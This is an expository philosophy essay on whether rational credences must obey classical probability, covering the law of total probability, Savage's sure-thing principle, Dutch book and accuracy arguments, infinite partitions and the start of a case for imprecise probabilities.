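# Must a Rational Agent's Credences Obey Classical Probability? Coherence, the Law of Total Probability and the Sure-Thing Principle

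## Credences, the law of total probability and the sure-thing principle

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A traveller who is 80 per cent confident that a train will run late has a credence of 0.8 that it will. On the classical view, which philosophers call Probabilism, a rational agent's credences must follow the rules of probability. None can be negative, and the credences in a list of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, must sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* counts Probabilism as one of the two core norms of the Bayesian approach to belief.

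Not everyone accepts that a rational agent's credences must obey classical probability. Some philosophers and statisticians let an agent hold a set of probability functions, where the classical view requires a single one. Others use the probability calculus of quantum theory, and still others ask less of reasoners with limited time and memory. Much of the disagreement concerns the law of total probability, which follows from the classical rules, and the sure-thing principle, a companion rule about choice.

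### Events, partitions and conditional credence

Probability theory treats a claim as an event, the set of all the ways the world might be in which the claim is true. "And" then corresponds to the overlap of two such sets, "or" to their union, and "not" to everything outside a set. The claim can be about anything. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) thought it more probable that a Republican would win the presidency in 1996 than that snow would fall on Chicago in May 1994, and thought the snow more probable than that Adolf Hitler was still alive. He acknowledged that many people hold that such statements mean nothing precise, and he responded by tying them to choices. Roughly, a person finds one event more probable than another if she would rather receive a prize if the first event occurs than receive the same prize if the second does.

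A partition is a list of events, exactly one of which must occur. For example, "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" form a partition, as do the possible winners of an election.

A conditional credence is an agent's credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true, such as her credence that a match will go ahead, supposing it rains. She can have a firm view about how rain would affect the match even if she thinks rain very unlikely. Savage also interpreted conditional probability as the probability a person would assign to a claim after observing that the condition holds. The two interpretations give the same number for an agent who updates by conditionalization, but they can differ for other agents.

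### The law and where it comes from

For an event B and its negation, the law of total probability is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not-B) × P(A given not-B).

If the partition has more cases, the sum has one such term for each. The credence in A is therefore an average of the credences in A given each case, weighted by how likely the agent finds that case.

Suppose a builder is waiting for a delivery of steel. Let B be "the steel arrives this week" and A "the job finishes on time". Her credences are P(B) = 0.5, P(A given B) = 0.8 and P(A given not-B) = 0.6. Then P(A) must be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If her P(A) is 0.75 instead, her credences are inconsistent, but she could fix this by raising P(B) to 0.75. If her P(A) is 0.55, no change to P(B) will help, because an average of 0.8 and 0.6 cannot fall below 0.6. She would have to change P(A) or at least one of the conditional credences.

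The derivation takes three lines.

1. A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)".
2. So P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).
3. P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), and likewise for not-B; put these into line 2.

In the builder's case the two products are 0.4 and 0.3. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014) identifies the assumption behind each line. Line 1 relies on the distributive rule of Boolean logic, which lets us split A into "A and B" or "A and not-B". Line 2 relies on additivity, which says that the probability of one or the other of two mutually exclusive claims is the sum of their probabilities. Line 3 uses the ratio formula, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is defined only when P(B) is above zero.

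Line 3 relies on the ratio formula, which can be read as a definition or as a norm. If it defines conditional credence, an agent cannot violate it. If her conditional credence is instead how confident she is in A supposing B, the formula is a norm she can break, since that confidence may differ from the ratio of her credence in A-and-B to her credence in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* treat the choice between these readings as open to debate. Savage instead began by defining, in terms of a person's preferences among acts, what it is for her to find one event more probable than another *given* a third. He then showed that, if her comparisons are fine-grained enough, the ratio is the only probability function that fits them.

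Line 2 covers only sums of finitely many probabilities. Adding infinitely many requires a stronger assumption, countable additivity. Savage declined to make it a postulate, saying that he knew of no argument for requiring it. Nearly all of the dispute concerns the law for finite partitions, which does not depend on countable additivity.

The three lines also assume that P is the same function in every term, which is easy to miss in the notation. Rivals to the classical view differ over which of these elements they give up or limit.

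- Quantum models drop line 1 for certain pairs of claims, those that an agent cannot settle together. For such a pair, A need not be equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)".
- Advocates of imprecise probability give up the single function. Every function in the agent's set obeys the law, but the agent as a whole may have no one number for P(A), and the bounds on her credences need not add. If her credence in B ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the lower bound is 0.3 for B and also 0.3 for not-B, and those do not sum to 1.
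- Advocates of weaker coherence for limited reasoners keep the whole derivation as a standard and relax the demand that an agent meet it everywhere and at once. Even line 1 presupposes that the agent recognises two differently worded claims as equivalent, and recognising equivalences can take unlimited work. Savage saw the difficulty: a person who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could recite the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand.

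### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduced his principle with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. The businessman considers the next presidential election relevant to whether the property is a good buy. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

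According to the sure-thing principle, if you would choose an act on learning that an event happened, and also on learning that it did not, you should choose it without knowing. Savage added that you should definitely prefer the act if you would definitely prefer it in one case and would not prefer the alternative in the other, provided you do not regard the first case as virtually impossible. He admitted that the principle seldom settles a real decision, but he knew of no other rule of choice outside logic that people accept so readily, except possibly the rule that preferences form a consistent ranking. He left the principle informal because it relies on an undefined notion of "knowing". *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) explains that he used it to motivate formal axioms, the best known of which he labelled P2.

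The principle resembles the law of total probability, and people sometimes treat it as the same thing in other words. It is not. The law constrains beliefs and the principle constrains choices, and an agent can satisfy either without the other. A forecaster who never chooses anything can still break the law. In the other direction, take a person who ranks acts purely by their worst possible outcome and has no credences at all. If buying has the better worst outcome under a Republican, and also under a Democrat, then it has the better worst outcome overall, so she will reason exactly as the businessman did. (She can fail Savage's stricter clause, since a gain in one case does not move her if the worst outcome lies in the other.)

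What connects the two rules is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by credence. Give the businessman some invented numbers. Buying is worth 10 to him under a Republican and 4 under a Democrat; not buying is worth 6 and 2. His credence in a Republican win is 0.8. Then

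- buying: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
- not buying: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

The difference is 0.8 × (10 − 6) + 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 3.6. Both brackets are positive because buying is better in each case, and the weights cannot be negative, so the total is positive whatever his credence that the Republican will win. This proves that an expected-utility maximiser obeys the principle. Expected utility has the same weighted-average form as the law of total probability, with utilities in place of credences in A.

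The proof assumes that the weights are the same on both lines. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which they differ. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that his purchase would help the Democrat win. If it would cut the Republican's chance from 0.8 to 0.1, buying is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, while not buying is still worth 5.2. He should decline, even though, whichever candidate wins, he would rather have bought.

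Jeffrey repaired the principle by restricting it to cases where the event is independent of the act. Pearl thinks this excludes too many cases. People who seek a treatment may differ in age from those who do not, so age and treatment are correlated, but taking the treatment does not change anyone's age. In Pearl's version, the principle fails only where the act itself changes the chance of the event. Because this distinction is causal, he denies that the principle follows from logic or the probability calculus. He points out that a similar-looking claim about observation is false, since a dataset can show better outcomes for smokers among both men and women but worse outcomes for smokers overall.

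The cases must also form a partition, a result that Pearl credits to Robert Aumann and colleagues. For example, a bet might win if ticket 2 is drawn from three equally likely tickets. Someone who wants at least a 40 per cent chance of winning would take the bet if she learned that ticket 3 had lost, since her chance would then be one half. She would also take it if she learned that ticket 1 had lost. Her chance now is one third, so she is right to refuse, even though at least one of those two tickets must lose. The two cases cover every possibility, but they aren't a partition because they overlap when ticket 2 wins.

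### What counts as a violation

Researchers report violations of the law of total probability in people, markets and machines, and they use "violation" for at least three different findings.

The strict sense concerns one agent at one time. The builder who holds 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 but gives 0.55 for P(A) has incoherent credences. The classical arguments are meant to rule out this kind of incoherence. One of them is that a bookmaker could sell such an agent a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent loses money overall whatever happens.

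Psychologists who report violations of the law of total probability often mean that the choice rate in one experimental condition is not a weighted average of the rates in the others. Blutner and beim Graben give an example of the disjunction effect, in which people take an act under either known outcome of an event but decline it when the outcome is unknown. Students were told to imagine that they had passed an exam, that they had failed it, or that they did not yet know the result. The shares who would buy a holiday were 0.54, 0.57 and 0.32 respectively. Blutner and beim Graben write these as P(B given A), P(B given not-A) and P(B), and the last lies outside the range of the other two. But the three figures are frequencies of a decision, gathered under three different states of knowledge, and no student need hold any of them as a credence. Treating them as values of one probability function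 assumes that knowing the exam result makes no difference to a student beyond the difference made by the result itself. The data may refute that assumption even if every student's credences are coherent.

A third usage concerns time. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, on which, roughly, an agent's credence today should equal the credence she expects to have later. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, gives a general form: today's credence in A is the sum, over everything the agent might learn, of her credence that she will learn it times the credence in A that her updating rule would then produce. This is the law of total probability if her rule is to adopt her present conditional credences when the evidence comes in. Under other rules, the two can differ. A sober man may be nearly certain that ten drinks would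 make him a dangerous driver, and equally certain that after ten drinks he would feel perfectly safe. His present credence is far from his expected future one, and it would be foolish to bring them together. Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that Reflection faces numerous apparent counterexamples. The general form avoids this one because it applies only to updating rules that the agent endorses, and the sober man does not endorse drink as a way of learning about his driving. Whether or not the example counts against Reflection, his present credences can satisfy the law of total probability exactly.

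### Ideal, actual and designed agents

The law and the principle also come up in answers to different questions: how an ideal agent should reason, how people and AI systems do reason, and how an engineer should build an agent. Answering one does not settle the others.

From the start, Savage distinguished two uses of his postulates, as a crude prediction of how people behave and as a standard of consistency like logic, and only the second mattered to him. He expected people to depart from the postulates, sometimes flagrantly, and proposed treating these departures as slips in reasoning. On this view, an experiment in which most people violate the sure-thing principle does not count against it, just as a class's arithmetic errors do not count against arithmetic. But Savage conceded that he did not see how to refute someone who makes no mistakes in logic and simply prefers to violate the postulates.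 He could only report that catching himself in circular preferences felt much like finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he then no longer held one of the preferences. Violations that people stand by after reflection might therefore count against the standard in a way that careless ones do not.

Design is different again, because coherence takes computation and a designer may be able to get good behaviour with less of it. Pearl insists that people who build robots to understand causal talk should ensure that the sure-thing principle holds in the robots' logic. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that a robot needs a credence for every event, or that it should spend time checking that all its credences satisfy the law of total probability.

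## The case that coherence requires classical probability

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for partial belief, and in 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its standard form. Both men tied credences to bets. The argument built on their work is that an agent whose credences break the laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Later philosophers added an argument that doesn't involve money, which is that such credences are further from the truth than they need to be, however the world turns out. In this section, coherence means avoiding a sure loss in the first argument and avoiding needless inaccuracy in the second.

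### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

A unit bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The betting argument assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim values a unit bet on it at 0.6 and will buy or sell the bet at that price. Prices scale with the stake, so her price for a bet that pays 0.2 is 0.12.

The Dutch book theorem says that if an agent's prices break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she loses whatever happens. The proof treats each rule separately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct the bets for each. If the agent gives a bet a negative price, such as −0.1, she will pay someone 0.1 to take it and may have to pay out on the bet as well. If she prices a logical truth at 0.9, she will sell a bet on it for 0.9 and have to pay out 1. Additivity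 needs three bets. Suppose two claims cannot both be true, and she prices each at 0.3 but prices "one or the other" at 0.5. The bookmaker sells her the two separate bets for 0.6 in total and buys the combined bet from her for 0.5. Whatever she wins on the separate bets she owes on the combined one, so she loses 0.1. If her price for the combined bet were above 0.6, the bookmaker would make the opposite trades.

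This theorem is only half of what the argument needs. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that it leaves open the possibility that everyone is exposed to sure losses, including people who obey the rules of probability. Obeying the rules would then be no protection. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse: if an agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. This follows because each bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no finite set of these bets can do that.

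### Called-off bets and a book against the builder

The law of total probability contains conditional credences, which do not correspond to ordinary bets. De Finetti therefore used called-off bets. A called-off bet on A given B pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the seller refunds the price. De Finetti took an agent's credence in A given B to be the price at which she would buy or sell this bet.

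The ratio formula then follows, because two ordinary bets can do the job of a called-off bet. Call the price of the called-off bet x. A unit bet on "A and B" supplies the winnings, and a bet that pays x if B is false supplies the refund. The first costs P(A and B) and the second costs x × P(not-B). The pair gives the agent exactly what the called-off bet gives her, so it should cost the same:

x = P(A and B) + x × P(not-B), and so x × P(B) = P(A and B).

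That is the ratio formula. If the agent prices the called-off bet and the pair differently, a bookmaker can sell her the one she prices higher and buy the other from her.

Now return to the builder, with P(B) = 0.5 for the steel arriving, and P(A given B) = 0.8 and P(A given not-B) = 0.6 for the job finishing on time. The law requires P(A) = 0.7, but suppose her P(A) is 0.6. A bookmaker makes four deals with her, all at her own prices:

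- He buys from her a unit bet on A for 0.6.
- He sells her a called-off bet on A given B for 0.8.
- He sells her a called-off bet on A given not-B for 0.6.
- He sells her, for 0.1, a bet that pays 0.2 if B is true.

His profit on each deal is as follows.

| What happens | Bet on A | A given B | A given not-B | Bet on B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel arrives, job on time | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
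| Steel arrives, job late | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| No steel, job on time | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| No steel, job late | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The builder loses 0.1 in every case, which is the gap between her 0.6 and the 0.7 that the law requires. One of the two called-off bets will be in force whether or not the steel arrives, so together they amount to a bet on A. This bet costs her 0.8 if the steel arrives and 0.6 if it doesn't. The small bet on B evens out the difference. She pays 0.1 for it and gets 0.2 back only if the steel arrives, so her total outlay is 0.7 either way. She has therefore bought a bet on A for 0.7 and sold the same bet for 0.6.

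A bookmaker could make the loss as large as he liked by raising the stakes, so the size of the loss means little unless the stakes are capped. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe the case where each stake is at most 1. For unconditional credences, the largest sure loss then equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation needs to lower her credences by 0.2 in total, and she loses 0.2 to a bookmaker who sells her both bets for 1.2 and pays out 1. So an agent who cannot reach full coherence still reduces her largest sure loss by moving closer to it.

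De Finetti's reading of conditional credence has a known weakness, which Hájek illustrates with an example adapted from Howson. Supposing that the CIA is spying on you, you probably think it unlikely that you will ever know, since its agents hide such things well. Yet you should pay a high price for a bet that you will know, called off if there is no spying, because you can settle the bet only after finding out that the CIA is spying, and by then you do know. The price follows what you would believe on learning the condition, which here differs from what you believe on supposing it. The problem arises because you are betting on your own future knowledge, so it does not affect the builder's bets on steel and a finishing date.

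### What a sure loss proves

The argument is weak if read literally, as a warning about money. The builder can refuse to bet, and she may have good reason to think she will never meet a bookmaker who knows her prices and takes whichever side suits him.

Hájek found a neater objection. If the bookmaker takes the opposite side of all four deals, the builder gains 0.1 in every case. Reversing the bets in any Dutch book likewise turns the sure loss into a sure gain, so every incoherent agent is also open to a "good book", a set of bets at her own prices that guarantees a profit. (Hájek also calls this a "Czech book", the name used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) A coherent agent who trades only at exactly her own prices can never have one. So one could argue, apparently with equal justification, that a rational agent ought to violate the rules of probability.

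Hájek also supplied the reply, which changes the bets the agent will accept. The original argument covers only bets that she regards as exactly fair, but she should also accept bets that she regards as better than fair. A coherent agent whose credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain will pay 0.5 for a unit bet on rain and 0.4 for a unit bet on no rain. She spends 0.9 and collects 1 whether or not it rains. Because coherent agents can now make sure gains too, such gains no longer count in favour of incoherence. But coherent agents still cannot suffer a sure loss from a finite set of bets, since each bet they accept has an expected value of at least zero.

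This restores the asymmetry between gains and losses, but it doesn't address the builder who refuses to bet. Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better answer. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he complained that the incoherent person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". This is true of the builder, who values a bet on A at 0.6 when it is offered whole and at 0.7 when it is offered in pieces. The bookmaker only exposes this inconsistency, which exists whether or not she bets. Good books are no defence on this reading either, because they exploit the same double valuation in the other direction.

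Some philosophers want to show that the fault lies in the credences alone, as the fault in believing a contradiction lies in the beliefs alone. To do this, David Christensen imagined a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent credences would justify this agent in accepting a guaranteed loss, those credences are defective in anyone. The encyclopedia's objection is that the simple agent's credences justify nothing until they combine with her preferences, so the defect belongs to the combination. Its narrower conclusion is that, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide the valuation of bets, incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates her options, though removing it may not always be worth the trouble.

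### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce set out to defend Probabilism without mentioning bets. He argued that credences are meant to represent the world, and that incoherent credences represent it less accurately than they could. The mathematics goes back to de Finetti, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed Joyce's argument at length.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* introduces this style of argument with all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose a true belief adds a fixed amount to a person's score, a false belief subtracts a larger amount, and suspending judgement scores zero. Someone who believes two claims that cannot both be true has at least one false belief, so her total is below zero whatever the facts are. She would have scored higher by suspending judgement on both.

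The usual penalty for a credence is its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. An agent's Brier score is the sum of these penalties over all her credences, and lower is better. If she has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, she scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, because exactly one of the two is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case. The first pair is therefore less accurate in every possible world, and the agent can work this out without knowing anything about the claim.

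The general theorem is that for any incoherent credences in finitely many claims, some coherent credences have a better Brier score in every possible case. The converse also holds, as it does for betting, so no rival scores better than a coherent set of credences in every case.

A graph shows why, with credence in the claim on one axis and credence in its negation on the other. The point (1, 0) represents the claim being true and (0, 1) represents it being false. The coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). The path between these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end of the line is 0.02 (the squared distance to the line) plus 0.50 (the squared distance from there to the end). Moving to (0.5, 0.5)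 therefore reduces the squared distance to the truth by 0.02, whether the claim is true or false.

The same picture holds for more claims, with one dimension per claim. Each possible world is a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the claims in that world, 1 for true and 0 for false. Coherent credences are the weighted averages of these points. Additivity follows from this. In any world, the truth value of A equals the truth value of "A and B" plus that of "A and not-B" (1 = 1 + 0, 1 = 0 + 1 or 0 = 0 + 0). Averaging preserves this equation, so coherent credences satisfy it too.

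The builder's credences are not such a mixture. The ratio formula gives her 0.4 for "A and B" and 0.3 for "A and not-B", which sum to 0.7, but her credence in A is 0.6. The nearest mixture is roughly 0.367, 0.267 and 0.633. Her Brier score is 0.81 if the job finishes on time without the steel and 0.61 otherwise, and moving to the mixture would lower it by about 0.003 in every case. This form of the argument applies the score only to unconditional credences, so it establishes the additive step in the law of total probability but assumes the ratio formula.

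The argument depends heavily on squaring the distances. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so the incoherent pair is no worse. The result is worse for Probabilism when there are three horses in a race. A credence of one third in each horse scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever horse wins, while a credence of zero in each scores 1. An agent who is certain that every horse will lose therefore always gets a lower penalty than one who divides her credence evenly.

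Defenders of the accuracy argument rule out plain distance by requiring a "strictly proper" measure, such as the Brier score. On a strictly proper measure, any agent with probabilistic credences expects her own credences to score better than any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists several attempts to justify the choice of measure from more basic principles, two of which single out the Brier score, and describes strictly proper measures as now the most common assumption. The requirement risks circularity, because it protects probabilistic credences from being self-undermining but does not protect others. Defenders can reply that someone who knows nothing about three horses is plainly reasonable to divide her credence evenly among them, and that a measure does not measure accuracy if it always scores those credences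 worse than certainty that no horse will win. This reply is persuasive about the horses, but it less clearly supports the requirement for every probabilistic credence function.

De Finetti proved that his two standards, no sure loss and no domination in Brier score, are equivalent for an agent with finitely many forecasts, so the two arguments reach the same requirement from different premises. This equivalence can fail in other settings. Steeger (2024), in *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories*, finds a quantum state whose estimates of chances avoid domination but still allow a sure loss.

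### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without using bets or scores. He started with numbers for how plausible one claim is given another. He required that the plausibility of not-A depend only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on that of A and that of B given A. With some smoothness conditions, he concluded that any such system is probability theory on a different scale. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, built a system with twelve possible worlds that meets these requirements, yet no rescaling turns it into probability. Cox's proof needs the rule for "and" to be associative, so that it doesn't matter how one groups three claims. His requirements guarantee this only for combinations of values that actually occur, and a finite system has too few of them. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem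 Revisited*, Halpern conceded that Cox had recognised the gap and filled it by assumption, but found the assumptions hard to regard as natural. Some repairs need infinitely many possible worlds, and one adds imaginary coin tosses to a finite system to get them. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from different requirements and reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that all plausibilities are comparable or densely packed. So Cox's approach may well survive, but his two simple requirements do not establish Probabilism by themselves.

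### What the arguments assume

The betting argument assumes that an agent has one price at which she will either buy or sell. Someone who would pay no more than 0.5 for a bet on A, and would not sell one for less than 0.7, will refuse the bookmaker's first deal, and the book never gets started. (Whether she is rational is the subject of the next section.)

Even when an agent has a single price for each bet, that price need not equal her credence. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and uses both to value a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. At a price q, she gains 1 − q if the claim is true and loses q if it is false. She considers the bet fair when 0.6 × (1 − q) = 0.6 × q, which makes q = 0.5. She will price a bet on the negation at 0.5 too, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. The Dutch book argument gets a price of 0.6 only by weighting the losing case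 by one minus her credence in the claim, ignoring her actual credence in the negation. Brian Hedden has pointed out that this assumes the two credences sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove. The accuracy argument avoids this problem and is the better of the two for this agent.

The argument also assumes that the agent values each bet separately and that a set of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Hájek calls this the package principle. It fails for someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home, since she might risk two dollars on either of two bets but not on both. Hájek also imagines a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes him less likely to win the second. The standard remedy for the bus-fare problem is to pay the winnings in units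 of utility. But philosophers usually define utility using a representation theorem like Savage's, which derives both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. As Hájek notes, anyone who relies on such a theorem already has an argument for Probabilism and doesn't need the betting argument. The accuracy argument also relies on addition, since it sums the errors on separate claims into one score.

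Both arguments depend on every claim turning out either true or false. The bookmaker has to know which bets to pay, and the corners in the geometric picture have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. Critics who use a non-classical logic or a quantum model propose a different list of corners, which would give different mixtures.

Both also assume unlimited logical ability. By their standards, a person is incoherent if she is only 90 per cent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard of the proof, even if she has weighed her evidence perfectly.

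Most of these assumptions are easy to accept in the builder's case. Steel either arrives or it doesn't, and the logic is trivial. If the stakes are small, the package principle is plausible too. Her best defence would be that she has no single price for a bet on A.

### Infinite partitions

All of this concerns finite lists of cases. De Finetti allowed a bookmaker only finitely many bets, so his standard of coherence requires only finite additivity. If the partition has infinitely many cases, an agent can meet that standard and still break the law of total probability.

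Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then a machine prints a positive integer. If the coin lands heads, the machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If it lands tails, no integer is more likely than any other. The agent must then have a credence of zero in each integer given tails, because the same positive credence in each would add up to more than 1 after enough integers. Finite additivity permits this, but countable additivity doesn't, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero and the credences should add up to 1.

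Suppose the machine prints 7. The agent's credence in "heads and 7" was 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256, and her credence in "tails and 7" was zero. By the ratio formula, her credence in heads given 7 is 1, and the same is true for every other integer the machine could print. Her credence in heads is 0.5, which cannot be a weighted average of these conditional credences because they all equal 1. The example goes back to Dubins's *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (1975).

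Statisticians call this a failure of conglomerability. Credences are conglomerable over a partition if, whenever the credences in a claim given each case all lie between two bounds, the unconditional credence in the claim does too. De Finetti noticed around 1930 that credences that are finitely but not countably additive can fail this test.

The agent in the coin example could satisfy the law of total probability by becoming certain of heads now, though that would be a strange view of a fair coin. *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) describes a case, which it traces to Paul Lévy, where no credence would satisfy the law. Two positive integers are picked at random, with no pair likelier than any other, and the agent considers the claim that the second is larger. Given that the first is 7, only seven of the infinitely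 many possible second numbers fail to exceed it, so her credence in the claim is 1. Given that the second is 7, only six possible first numbers are smaller, so her credence is 0. The same holds for every other number, so the law requires an unconditional credence of 1 when applied to the first number and 0 when applied to the second, and she must break it on at least one of the two partitions.

Schervish and colleagues worked out how large such failures can be. Any finitely additive probability function is a mixture of a countably additive part and a "purely" finitely additive part, which has no countably additive component. Let β be the weight on the second part. They proved that, for any countable partition, the credence in a claim can't be more than β above all its conditional credences or more than β below all of them. They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, some claim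 and some partition come as close to that limit as you like. In the example of the machine's integer, β is 0.5, which comes from the tails half of the setup, and the gap between the credence in tails (0.5) and the credence in tails given any number (0) is also 0.5.

The limit exists because the agent's credences in the cells of a countable partition can add up to less than 1. Her credences in the individual integers are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 0.5, although she is certain that the machine will print one of them. In general, this shortfall is never more than β, and the law can be off by no more than the shortfall. If β is zero, the function is countably additive and the law holds over every countable partition, but if β is above zero, the law fails over at least one.

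The case for making countable additivity a requirement of coherence starts with another Dutch book. A bookmaker sells the agent a unit bet on tails for 0.5. For each integer, she also sells him, at a price of zero, a called-off bet on tails given that integer. She considers each of these deals fair. Exactly one of the called-off bets takes effect, and on that bet she owes 1 if the coin landed tails. This cancels any winnings from the first bet, so she is certain to lose the 0.5 she paid for it.

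This book requires infinitely many agreements, and there are reasons to distrust the package principle for infinite packages. Hájek reports a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. For each piece, taking it is better than leaving it, but taking all of them is a disaster. The three conclude that an agent can be perfectly rational and still be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book. Their point seems right, but the bookmaker's case is not much like Eve's, because all but one of the called-off bets are cancelled and the agent only ever settles two. The bookmaker could even offer the whole infinite list as one deal, "whatever number comes up, you owe me 1 if the coin landed tails", which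 makes it harder to blame the loss on the size of the package. However, the agent would refuse that deal at a price of zero, since she has a credence of 0.5 in tails, and a defender of finite additivity can say that this refusal is sensible.

The accuracy argument does not settle the matter. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) show that de Finetti's accuracy standard can extend to countably many forecasts even when they come from a probability that is finitely but not countably additive. An agent can therefore meet the extended standard and still be open to a sure loss from infinitely many bets.

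On the other side, countable additivity rules out a fair lottery over the positive integers. A countably additive agent has to put at least 99 per cent of her credence on some finite set of tickets, even if she has no reason to favour them over the rest. De Finetti and Savage both rejected countable additivity as a requirement of rationality, and a uniform credence seems at least permissible when nothing distinguishes the tickets. Critics add that it is hard to justify requiring additivity for countable partitions but not for uncountable ones. Requiring it for uncountable partitions would forbid a uniform credence over the points on a line segment, because each point gets zero credence, and almost nobody wants to forbid that.

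Kolmogorov, whose axioms are standard in modern probability theory, adopted countable additivity because it was expedient. The theorem of Schervish and colleagues shows that it is more than a convenience, because nobody can accept the fair lottery and also keep the law over all countable partitions. The lottery seems easier to give up for an agent who has to act, since without the law she can know now that any result of an experiment would move her credence in the same direction. But this is a judgement about which is worse to lose, and the Dutch book argument for finitely many bets does not settle it. An agent who prefers to keep the lottery can still keep part of the law, since Schervish and colleagues also show that some merely finitely additive probabilities can satisfy it on any finite list of partitions chosen in advance.

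## The case for sets of probabilities

The builder can avoid a sure loss to the bookmaker if she will pay no more than 0.5 for a unit bet on her job finishing on time and won't sell one for less than 0.7. The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and others hold that an agent can be right to leave such a gap, because her evidence may not favour any one number. They represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, an approach called imprecise probability. In this section, coherence means Walley's standard for buying and selling prices, which is stricter than avoiding a sure loss.

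### Evidence that doesn't fix a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a credence of 0.75 that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If you had this credence, it would be hard to explain why it was 0.75 and not 0.7497. A defender of single credences can reply that you have an exact credence but can't identify it by introspection. Levi agreed that this happens, but he thought the more interesting case was an agent who knows her own mind perfectly and still has no exact credence. Mark Kaplan added that a person who names 0.8 because someone insists on a number may have no reason for choosing 0.8.

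Two coins illustrate the argument from evidence. You have seen the first land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the second. If you are a classical agent, you will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 for both, although you have much more evidence about the first. A set of functions can represent this difference if they all assign 0.5 to heads on the first coin but together cover every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of the classical view reply that a single function can also represent it, through its conditional credences. One more toss will barely change your credence about the first coin, but it could change your credence about the second a lot. This is a good reply about belief, but it gives you no reason to prefer betting on the first coin, as many people do, because a unit bet on either coin is worth 0.5.

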